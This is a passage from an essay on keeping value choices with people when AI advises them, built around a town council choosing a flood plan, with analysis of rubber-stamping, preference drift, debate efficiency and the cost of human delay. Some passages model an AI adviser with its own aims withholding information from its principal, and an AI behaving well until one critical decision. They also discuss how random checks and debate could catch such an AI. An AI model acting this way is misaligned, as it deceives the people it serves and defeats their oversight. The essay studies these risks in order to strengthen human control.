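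The model leaves out that people are usually partly informed and may misjudge how far an adviser shares their aims. In the model, an uninformed principal approves the adviser's favorite project only because it is never worse than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole note that if some projects would do harm, the principal can refuse to approve anything until the adviser has ruled those out. The model also assumes that people who know the consequences know what they want. On a value question, a council may know every consequence and still have to work out its priorities, so being "informed" has to include having worked them out.

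Unlike in the model, the debaters in an advisory debate make no proposal, so a council that hasn't read the briefing has nothing to approve. This protects the council's role until somebody asks the AI which plan it would pick.

### How the choice could pass to the AI

After reading eighty pages on flood walls, people may naturally find it easiest to ask for a recommendation. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to managers who buy AI systems for decision support. A system that proposes the options and frames the tradeoffs can gain real authority even if a manager signs every decision. The trial in which analysts followed an agent's leaning 86% of the time fits this account.

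A recommendation also reflects the developer's priorities. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after alignment training, in which a developer trains a model toward values such as honesty and avoiding harm. Across 20 business decisions with two options each, the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about as rigid or more so. When the models ranked groups with a stake in a decision, the training changed which groups came first but didn't make the ranking neutral. Some rigidity is desirable, because the same training stops a model from recommending something dangerous. But a council that tells an AI the council's own priorities can't assume the recommendation reflects them.

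Routine approval is harder to notice. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) distinguish consulting an AI from delegating to it, which they define as adopting its recommendation or framing in a decision that matters, with little checking, comparison or thought. They warn that a person who formally supervises a system can end up approving its output by default if they lack the time, information or incentive to contest it. They acknowledge that nobody knows how common this is. Most studies measure whether people use AI or say they would, and few observe what people do with its advice when something is at stake.

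Organizations could look for rubber-stamping in their own records. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, suggests random audits to catch officials who approve recommendations faster than anyone could check them, and monitoring how often each official overrides the AI. Override rates are difficult to interpret, though. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal overrules the adviser with probability

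eE(1 − α)

With e at 0.95, a careless council (E = 0.05) whose adviser shares its preferences 40% of the time would override about 3% of proposals, and so would a careful council (E = 0.6) whose adviser shares them 95% of the time. The override rate alone therefore can't distinguish the two. A better test would be to occasionally insert a proposal that clearly violates the council's stated priorities, and count how many of these the council catches before being told about them.

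People may also get worse at deciding. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, cite an experiment in which people who learned a new programming library with AI help understood the concepts less well and were worse at finding errors, without saving a significant amount of time. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people have always given up skills to tools, but say that other people, such as the toolmakers, usually kept the skill, whereas an AI can take over a task and leave nobody who understands it.

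Weighing values is less clearly a skill of this kind. People don't forget that they care about their neighbors when an AI plans their flood defenses, but they might forget how to run a meeting where homeowners and renters want different things, or lose patience with it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say there is almost no research on how repeated delegation affects people's capacity to deliberate.

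Finally, the AI could learn from the council's past decisions how it weighs competing values, and predict its next decision. After fifty correct predictions, the council may see no point in reading the fifty-first briefing. How long the predictions stay correct depends on how stable people's priorities are.

### Do learned priorities go out of date?

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, a researcher rated six ideas from an AI and one idea written by people, which was the same both times. The study collected 7,938 ratings.

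Scores for the repeated idea rose by an average of 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance (p = 0.121), but individual scores changed much more. The reliability of the overall score was 0.586, where 1 would mean everyone gave the same score twice. A person's score had to change by about 4.4 points before the researchers could be confident the change wasn't noise.

Between the two occasions, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI to the first set of ratings and had it choose the new ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first batch, but the gain disappeared when the researchers subtracted the change in each person's score for the repeated idea. This correction relies on one idea per person, and the corrected result is compatible with a loss of up to 0.77 points or a gain of up to 0.45.

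Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much weight the scientists gave to originality, clarity and six other criteria, and found no significant change between the two occasions. So although the scientists were inconsistent in how they scored an idea, they were fairly consistent in what they looked for. This is mildly encouraging for an AI that learns a council's weights, because it suggests that the AI's picture of what people care about may not soon go out of date.

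There is better evidence that the weights people give to different considerations shift in moral choices. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, had people decide which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life they would gain, how many children depended on them and whether they had committed violent crimes. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 choices each over up to two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session.

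On average, people changed their answer to a repeated choice between 6% and 20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier, smaller study, found that people changed their answers to controversial cases 10% to 18% of the time over ten sessions. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model of each person's weights in each session. The weights shifted considerably for the 153 people in the least stable group, and an AI trained on one of their sessions made more and more errors on later choices in three of the four tests. Its errors grew more slowly for the other participants.

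So learned weights can go out of date within two weeks for some people. These were members of the public judging hypothetical patients, and a council with real constituents may be steadier. But a council's priorities have years to change, and an event such as a flood may give it good reason to change them. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) also found that many people's weights on patient features varied between sessions. It distinguishes these judgments about patients from broader values, such as putting equality before efficiency. Broader values could well be more stable.

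People's inconsistency also makes human choice harder to defend, because an AI could predict a person's answer better than their own previous answer does. Suppose a person gives their usual answer to a hard yes-or-no question 80% of the time and departs from it at random. An AI that always predicts the usual answer is right 80% of the time, but the person's answer from last week matches this week's only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The AI's prediction may also be a better guide to what the person cares about than an answer they give when tired.

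An AI should follow a person's change of mind but ignore changes caused by tiredness or boredom, and the two are hard to tell apart. Some of Keswani and colleagues' participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting bored, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, and we can't tell which from their choices alone. If the council lowers its weight on safety from 0.55 to 0.45 after hearing from renters, and splits the rest evenly, its best flood plan changes from Wall to Wetland. An AI that treats this change as noise will wrongly recommend Wall.

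Learning from past decisions causes another problem when the AI influenced them. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno describe a loop in which AI shapes people's behavior, and developers then train new models on records of that behavior as though AI had not influenced it. Suppose 40% of towns would choose a wall if left alone, but 70% of all decisions follow an AI adviser that always favors walls. Then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 82% of towns will choose a wall, and an AI that learns from those decisions will overestimate how many towns prefer one. To avoid this, a council would have to make some decisions without the AI's recommendation and have the AI learn only from those.

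### Why keep a person if the AI can predict the choice?

Suppose these problems have solutions, and an AI can predict what a council would decide after careful thought. Heidari and Mohseni consider a similar case, assuming that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human scientists. They argue that people should still decide which research questions matter and what the findings mean for them. Their reasons don't depend on the flaws of current AI, so most also apply to a council.

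One reason for people to keep making the value choices is that a prediction of what they would choose lacks the authority of their actual choice. Heidari and Mohseni draw a comparison with an election. Even if an AI knew for certain who would win, announcing the winner wouldn't replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. Similarly, a surgeon who knows exactly what a patient would say still has to ask. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes a related argument that a government's legitimacy depends on giving reasons, letting people participate and allowing review, as well as on accuracy. This argument is strong when a decision binds people who disagree with it, but matters much less when someone asks an AI to pick a restaurant. A family that loses its house to the Relocation plan can at least vote against the council, and it has a right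 to hear the council's reasons.

Another reason is that people partly form their values by deliberating. Heidari and Mohseni draw on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who thinks that the people affected settle what is significant by discussing it. Before the discussion, they may have no settled preference to predict. An AI could simulate the meeting to predict how it would end. But if the outcome depends on who speaks and which story people remember, the simulation will produce several endings, and somebody has to choose among them. If the meeting would always end the same way, the simulation might be accurate, but the residents still wouldn't have heard each other. That is a loss if they value the meeting itself and not only the flood plan.

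People are also a check on an AI whose aims differ from theirs. Heidari and Mohseni argue that nobody can confirm an AI's reliability or aims using only the systems in question, so the check needs people who understand the subject. They concede that this reason would weigh less if developers solved alignment and could prove it. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests how much it weighs until then. Suppose an adviser has aims of its own, and the principal's favorite plan gives it a fraction β of what its own favorite would. It gains from helping the principal become informed only if

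β > e

An adviser that knows little has reason to share what it knows, because it needs the principal's help to get anything done. An adviser with e = 0.95 has reason to withhold information unless the two favorites are almost equally good for it. The more capable an adviser is, the more closely its aims would therefore need to match the principal's before the principal could rely on it to share what it knows. Having debaters argue opposite sides reduces this danger, unless both have the same hidden aim.

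The last reason is responsibility. Heidari and Mohseni point out that current AI systems have no reputation at stake and that no professional body can discipline them, although people can hold the developers to account. Caputo worries about "value laundering", in which an AI makes a political choice look like a technical result. Officials can then blame the machine for an outcome that somebody's priorities produced. American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, including 445 they classed as high-impact, so this could happen in many places. Caputo would require agencies to record how they set any parameter that reflects a value, such as the weight given to each factor or which errors to tolerate. An advisory debate already produces much of that record.

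### The case for letting the AI decide

Heidari and Mohseni admit that human judgment can be biased, slow and captured by narrow interests. The council members in the flood-plan example might all be homeowners who never think about renters. Caputo observes that well-resourced groups already dominate public participation in American rulemaking. An AI that had asked every resident might represent the town better than nine people who won a low-turnout election. Heidari and Mohseni welcome AI that gathers preferences and makes proposals.

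Defenders of human choice can answer that someone still has to decide whose preferences count and how to combine them, and that if the council doesn't, the AI's developer will. This is a good argument against handing the whole decision to a commercial product, but a weaker one against using an AI that follows rules the town has voted on. A council that is biased when it chooses flood plans may also be just as biased when it writes those rules. In practice, the comparison has to be between particular institutions and particular AI systems. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno make the same point about delegation in general, which can also give people expert help they could never have afforded.

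Delay does harm as well. In Caputo's example, the US government took three years to change one number, the limit on fine-particle air pollution, while it processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction to the rule. Meanwhile, people kept breathing the air that the old limit allowed. But officials probably spent much of that time on analysis and preparing for lawsuits, and relatively little on deciding how much health is worth. AI could shorten the analysis and legal preparation and leave that decision to people. In emergencies, Heidari and Mohseni would let a community hand even the interpretation of research to AI, provided that the stakes are exceptional and people have democratically decided to do so.

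The most difficult objection is that autonomy, which the proposal is meant to protect, includes the freedom to let someone else decide. Patients tell doctors to do what they think best, and savers leave their investments to a fund. Someone who would rather not spend time comparing heating systems can let an AI pick one without losing their autonomy. If people understand what they are giving up and can take it back, forcing them to read a briefing puts somebody else's idea of a good decision ahead of their own.

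This seems right for personal decisions, but a council holds its power on behalf of voters who elected it to use its judgment, so it can't give that power away as freely as a saver can hand over savings. Even an individual has reason to be careful about delegation that is hard to reverse. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the agent acts without asking and the principal can step in later at some cost. That works for a heating contract with a cancellation fee, but not for demolishing a neighborhood, which can't be undone.

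### What is left if people only ratify?

The arguments for human choice assume that people do the choosing. If the council approves nearly everything unread, each argument loses something different.

The argument from deliberation fails completely because nobody deliberated. The argument from authority keeps a little force, since voters can still remove the council, courts can review its decisions, and the family facing Relocation knows where to protest. But the council can only repeat the AI's reasons. Heidari and Mohseni try to prevent this by asking that people endorse what they adopt "for reasons they can state" and have real authority to reject it. A council member who had to explain in a sentence why safety outweighs continuity would at least have to think about it. An AI could write that sentence too, so questions at a public meeting would be a better test.

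How well people serve as a check depends on what the AI gets wrong. If the council examines 5% of proposals and approves the rest, a single disastrous proposal has a 95% chance of getting through. With 100 bad proposals, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

So even light checking will probably reveal an AI that misbehaves repeatedly, as long as the council chooses which proposals to examine at random and the AI can't tell which ones those are. Light checking won't stop an AI that behaves well until the one decision that matters. For that decision, the council needs a high E and the power to refuse the plan until the AI has shown that it isn't harmful.

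People may remain formally responsible for decisions they don't control, which may be worse than losing responsibility openly. Park notes that managers remain accountable for decisions whose boundaries a vendor has set. The manager who signs then takes the blame, while the vendor, who had more control, may take none. Aghion and Tirole report that some legal scholars think courts should hold directors more liable when they oversee fewer activities, because they then have more real control. By that logic, a council member who approves six AI proposals a year should be held more responsible for them than an official who approves six hundred, and whoever assigned the official that many should bear some of the remaining responsibility.

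The arguments for delegation are stronger under ratification, except for the argument that a principal is free to delegate, which doesn't justify pretending to decide. Voters who think the council weighed the plans have not agreed to let an AI weigh them. Ratification also keeps some of the delay, because proposals wait for a signature that adds almost nothing.

It would be better for people to make fewer decisions, make them properly, and delegate the rest openly. Heidari and Mohseni suggest something similar, noting that communities, like legislatures, save full deliberation for sufficiently important matters. Aghion and Tirole's formula for the benefit of extra checking, (1 − αe)B, gives a rough way to sort decisions. Suppose the flood plan has stakes (B) of 100 and the AI shares the council's preference 60% of the time (α = 0.6). With e at 0.95, the benefit is 43. For a road-repair schedule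 with stakes of 20 and agreement 90% of the time, it is 2.9. A little more attention to the flood plan is therefore worth about fifteen times as much as the same attention to road repairs. Instead of being informed on twelve decisions 5% of the time each, the council could be informed on one of them 60% of the time.

The council would then delegate road repairs under written priorities, with an end date and random checks. It would still have to estimate how often the AI shares its preferences, and that estimate would be too high if the AI hid its disagreements. When sorting decisions, the council should also consider who bears the consequences, since a decision with small stakes for the council may have large ones for a few renters. Judging those stakes for each decision on the list is itself a value choice, and the council can't delegate it without giving up control over the other value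 choices.

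## What does the arrangement cost in speed and competitiveness?

A council that keeps the important value choices needs time to make them, and the AI may have to wait. People spend that time checking disputed facts and weighing the goals. Recent theory suggests that the checking can take very little of people's time, but the weighing still takes as long as before.

### How little a judge has to read

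*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a debate the judge must read. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (yes-or-no values) that a judge must look up, in the data and the transcript together, to be sure of reaching the right answer when the honest debater plays well. The transcript itself can contain far more bits than that.

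The main technique is cross-examination. Suppose a circuit computes the answer. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which turns two yes-or-no inputs into one output by a simple rule, such as "yes if both are yes". Alice argues that the answer is no, and Bob argues that it is yes.

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob accepts her work or points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. If her own final gate reads "yes", he points to that.
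3. The judge looks up which gate Bob chose, Alice's output for it and its two inputs, and checks that single step.

If the true answer is yes, Alice can't arrive at "no" without getting at least one gate wrong, and Bob can find it. If the true answer is no, she can fill in every gate correctly and leave Bob nothing to point to. Identifying one gate takes log₂(size) bits, where size is the number of gates, and the output and two inputs take three more. So

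debate query complexity ≤ log₂(size) + 3

The judge needs to read 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates (2²⁰), and only 43 for one of a trillion gates. The judge can't do much better than this when every piece of data matters. If the judge looks up k bits, choosing each one after seeing the last, all the possible sequences of lookups together cover fewer than 2ᵏ different places, so covering a million relevant pieces of data takes at least 20 lookups.

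This is encouraging for the town's twelve factual debates. If a flood model has a million steps, the debaters can find the faulty one. But the number of bits a judge reads doesn't measure the effort involved, and judging one step in an argument about rainfall takes longer than checking a gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume the debaters have unlimited computing power, and they leave open whether debates between real language models need as little reading as the theory predicts.

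### Why the theorem doesn't cover the weighing

The theorem applies to yes-or-no questions with a fixed correct answer, and all parties must know the rule that determines it. It covers "Does Wall score higher than Wetland at weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2?" but not "How much should safety count?" If the council puts 0.4 on safety instead of 0.6, Bob can't point to a faulty gate. A debate can verify with little effort that a choice follows from the council's weights, but the council still has to set them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the effect of adding questions about human values as an open problem.

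*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgment as a black box that answers questions without following any rule the debaters can inspect. One of its examples is an AI that drafts contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and no expert has time to read every page of every training example. The paper proves that if a very long human review could confirm that a draft is correct, a debate can confirm it with a fixed number of human judgments, however long the draft is.

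The saving is possible because the debaters predict all the other judgments from what they learned about people in training. After training, the system consults no people and accepts one model's output unless the other model points out a flaw. That may be fine for decisions about commas, but for a flood plan the debaters would have to predict how the council weighs safety against continuity, which is the choice the arrangement is meant to leave to the council. The proof also assumes that each human answer is either fixed or drawn at random with fixed odds, but a council may not have an answer until it has talked the question through.

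### One day out of ten

Suppose a decision takes ten days, and the council spends one of them weighing the goals. If AI does the other nine days' work 100 times faster, the whole decision takes 9/100 + 1 = 1.09 days, which is about 9 times faster than before. A rival that automates everything takes a tenth of a day, which is 100 times faster.

Computer engineers know this pattern as Amdahl's law. If people account for a share h of the original time and AI speeds up the rest by a factor s, the overall gain is

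1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

With h at 0.1, the gain can never exceed 10, no matter how fast the AI becomes.

| AI speed-up | With one day of human weighing | Fully automated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.5 days | 5 days | 1.1 |
| 10 times | 1.9 days | 1 day | 1.9 |
| 100 times | 1.09 days | 0.1 days | 10.9 |
| 1,000 times | 1.009 days | 0.01 days | 101 |

The council takes one day in every row, but that day goes from a small part of the decision time to almost all of it. The ratio can be misleading, though, because the rival is never more than a day ahead on any one decision. A day makes little difference if the town then spends three years building a wall. The gap matters much more when each decision depends on the result of the last, as in a series of experiments. A hundred such decisions would take 109 days with the human step and 10 days without it.

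Once the AI is fast, shortening the human step helps more than speeding up the AI further. Making the AI 1,000 times faster instead of 100 raises the overall speedup only from 9.2 to 9.9 times. A clearer briefing that let the council decide in half a day would raise it from 9.2 to about 17.

### Five hours a day

The total workload also depends on how many decisions go to people. An AI that runs a city's roads, parks and permits might reach 400 decision points a day. Most would be routine, but suppose 5% involve a value choice, such as whether to close a playground for repairs during the school holidays. If each of those takes an official 15 minutes, the 20 choices take five hours, which one person can manage. Sending all 400 to people would take 100 hours a day and require more than twelve officials working eight-hour shifts.

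The five-hour estimate holds only if the AI identifies the value choices perfectly. Suppose it misses 10% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the 380 routine decisions. Each day, the official then reviews 18 real value choices and 19 false alarms, which together take over nine hours, and two value choices go through without anyone seeing them. Even a 5% false alarm rate nearly doubles the work because routine decisions far outnumber value choices.

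Questions also wait while the official is off work. If they arrive evenly around the clock and the official works eight hours a day, two thirds of them arrive outside working hours and wait eight hours on average. The average question therefore waits more than five hours before anybody starts on the 15 minutes of thought. The city could hire people for the night shift, or let the AI do work that doesn't depend on the answer while it waits.

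### Tools and agents

People were arguing about the drawbacks of such waiting long before language models. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, a group worried about the dangers of AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of the critique. In Karnofsky's account, both a tool and an agent calculate which action would do best on some measure. The tool then tells the user the action and its likely effects, while the agent carries the action out. Google Maps is a tool because it suggests a route, and a driver who dislikes the route can change the settings. Karnofsky expected a very capable tool AI to be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than an agent.

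*Tools versus agents* gives an example of why this arrangement is attractive. A tool asked to prevent human suffering might come up with two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases. A person can reject the first plan before anything happens.

An advisory debate is close to Karnofsky's "tool AI", but it leaves more to the user. Google Maps is built on the assumption that a good route is mainly a fast one, and a flood-plan adviser built the same way would need a measure of a good plan before it could suggest one. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* classes Karnofsky's proposal as a planning oracle.

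In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern makes the competitive case against tools, based partly on Amdahl's law. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, the firm can at most double the system's speed while it keeps the overseer, and a competitor without one will beat it. Gwern also argues that customers want results more than advice. They want to arrive somewhere without driving, and they have little use for a stock tip that is good for a few microseconds. In chess tournaments that allowed computer help, people at first chose most of the moves themselves, but by about 2007, human mistakes such as clicking on the wrong square increasingly decided the games.

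Gwern also argues that agents are better at thinking. A system that can choose which data to collect, how long to calculate and which software to use will learn more than one that passively answers questions. An agent can also imitate a tool by only reporting, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as the tool at any task.

This second argument only slightly weakens the case for an advisory debate. The debaters can act as agents while they investigate, running their own simulations and deciding which records to search, and still leave the choice of plan to the council. Chess is also a poor guide to value choices. The people in those tournaments had become worse than the computer at reaching an agreed goal, whereas a council has to decide what the goal is.

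The argument from delay is much stronger. Gwern accepts that regulation, or fear of rare disasters and of many systems failing together, may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. The essay also describes signs that American drone crews were becoming rubber stamps under operational pressure, which would leave their authority mostly formal. The pressure depends on who else is competing. A trading firm can lose its business to faster rivals in a month, but a town making decisions about its river doesn't face that risk. If the law requires every firm in an industry to wait for human consent, they are all slower, but none loses customers to the others as a result.

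Developers have since built many agents, much as Gwern predicted. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that AI researchers are spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Gwern also notes that GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, could act like an agent, so a system designed as a tool may become one too.

### How much people still steer

The cost of the human step depends on how much AI can do without people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this with the time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long it takes a human expert) that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler,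 2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3.

A doubling every 3.6 months is roughly a tenfold increase each year. If the number of value choices in a task grew in proportion to its length, agents would go within a year from tasks that raise two of them to tasks that raise twenty. METR doesn't count value choices, and their number may well grow more slowly, since many steps in a long task don't interest the principal. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that they have clear success criteria and need little background, and that agents do worse on messier tasks.

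Models also do worse on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But within a year, the newest models had gone from clearly below METR's bar for designing evaluations to borderline above it. So people may still improve a decision by contributing more than their priorities, though that may soon change.

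People remain closely involved inside the companies that build AI. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole, although AI is automating some parts of it with people still involved. Udinmwen reports that agents at OpenAI finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used both companies' internal data to estimate the length of real task that AI completes 80% of the time. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, summarizes the results as about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 to 41 times longer.

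These figures suggest that asking people to make the value choices currently adds little delay, at least in software. If an engineer is already steering the work, one more question about priorities adds minutes. But most of that steering is presumably technical, and it will shrink as the models improve. The value choices would then be the only reason left to wait, so the delay will seem larger in a few years even if people make those choices just as quickly.

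Waiting may also set some developers back further than it used to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, a week of waiting gives up as much progress as two weeks did before. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the plausible range is about 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has also credited the company's recent gains to AI that helps improve itself, while insisting that people will keep oversight.

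### Asking people less often

A principal can reduce the delay by answering fewer questions or answering them at better times. Every way of doing this needs a rule about which questions reach a person, and that rule includes some of the value judgments people would otherwise make.

The simplest rule reserves large or irreversible choices for people. A rough version has the AI ask when

q × L > D

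where q is the chance that the principal would choose differently, L is the loss if the AI chooses wrongly and D is the cost of waiting. With a 10% chance of disagreement, a $20,000 loss and a $500 delay, asking is worth $2,000 and the AI should wait. If the council could undo the choice for $1,000, asking would be worth only about $100, and the AI should go ahead and report what it did.

The difficulty is in deciding how to measure L. Moving a bus stop may cost the city $2,000 and be easy to reverse, but it could leave the residents of a care home unable to reach a doctor for months. An AI that measures losses only in the city's money won't ask the council about the move. A rule based on price alone would also allow an old tree to be cut down without a question, because the work costs little, even though it can't be undone. The council therefore has to say whose losses count and which kinds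 of harm always require a question. An AI that estimates q also needs a model of the council's priorities.

Standing rules go further by settling a whole class of choices in advance. A driver who tells Google Maps to avoid toll roads makes a value choice once, and the software applies it to every later trip. If written rules covered half of the city's 20 daily value choices, they would save two and a half hours a day. If writing them took 40 hours of meetings, the city would recover that time in 16 working days. Rules work best when applying them takes no further judgment. An AI can simply follow "Never close a playground in August", but "Avoid serious disruption to families" would leave it to decide what is serious, so the AI would be making the value choices instead of the council. However, a precise rule can apply in cases where it shouldn't. The playground rule would keep a playground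 open in August even if a swing was about to collapse.

With batching, people still make the choices but handle similar ones together. Suppose each choice takes 15 minutes, 10 to learn the background and 5 to decide. If the day's 20 choices fall into four types, an official who learns the background once for each type needs 4 × 10 + 20 × 5 = 140 minutes instead of 300. With one session a day, the average question waits twelve hours, so batching suits permits better than emergencies such as burst pipes. It also matters who groups the choices, because a decision about a bus stop will probably get less thought if it is filed with nineteen others under "minor savings" than if it is filed under "access to health care".

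Finally, the AI can wait until somebody answers, which is the fallback Irving and Askell suggested. This protects the principal from a choice it never made, and is usually easy to reverse. But inaction favors whoever prefers the status quo. If the council never decides on the flood plan, taxpayers on the hill save money while the families by the river keep the risk. Anyone who prefers the status quo, including a debater assigned to defend it, can win by raising questions that delay the decision. For some decisions, a cheap temporary measure such as sandbags is a better default than inaction.

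### Where waiting is cheap

The cost of waiting depends mostly on what happens in the meantime. Suppose the town has a 2% chance each year of a flood that does $30 million of damage, and a plan would prevent all of it. Each year of delay then costs an average of $600,000, or about $1,600 a day. A day of careful deliberation is well worth that for a project that will shape the town for fifty years. Two years of postponed meetings would cost an average of $1.2 million, but AI could help avoid most of that by preparing the briefing sooner.

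Waiting also does little harm for most laws, budgets, building projects and non-urgent treatments. Their results take months or years, so a few days of thought add little delay, and a mistake would do enough harm to justify them. People can also start deliberating before the AI finishes. For example, a council can discuss how much it cares about continuity while the AI is still working out what the wall would cost.

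Waiting is a serious disadvantage in trading, in defending computer networks against automated attacks, in research where thousands of small decisions follow one another, and in any emergency. If a river is rising and opening a floodgate would save the town center but flood forty farms, the council can't spend a day on the tradeoff, because the center would flood in the meantime. People can make that choice only by setting a rule in advance. The council can decide in a dry month which land the gates may flood and what the town will pay the farmers, and the AI can then open the gates during a flood without consulting anyone.
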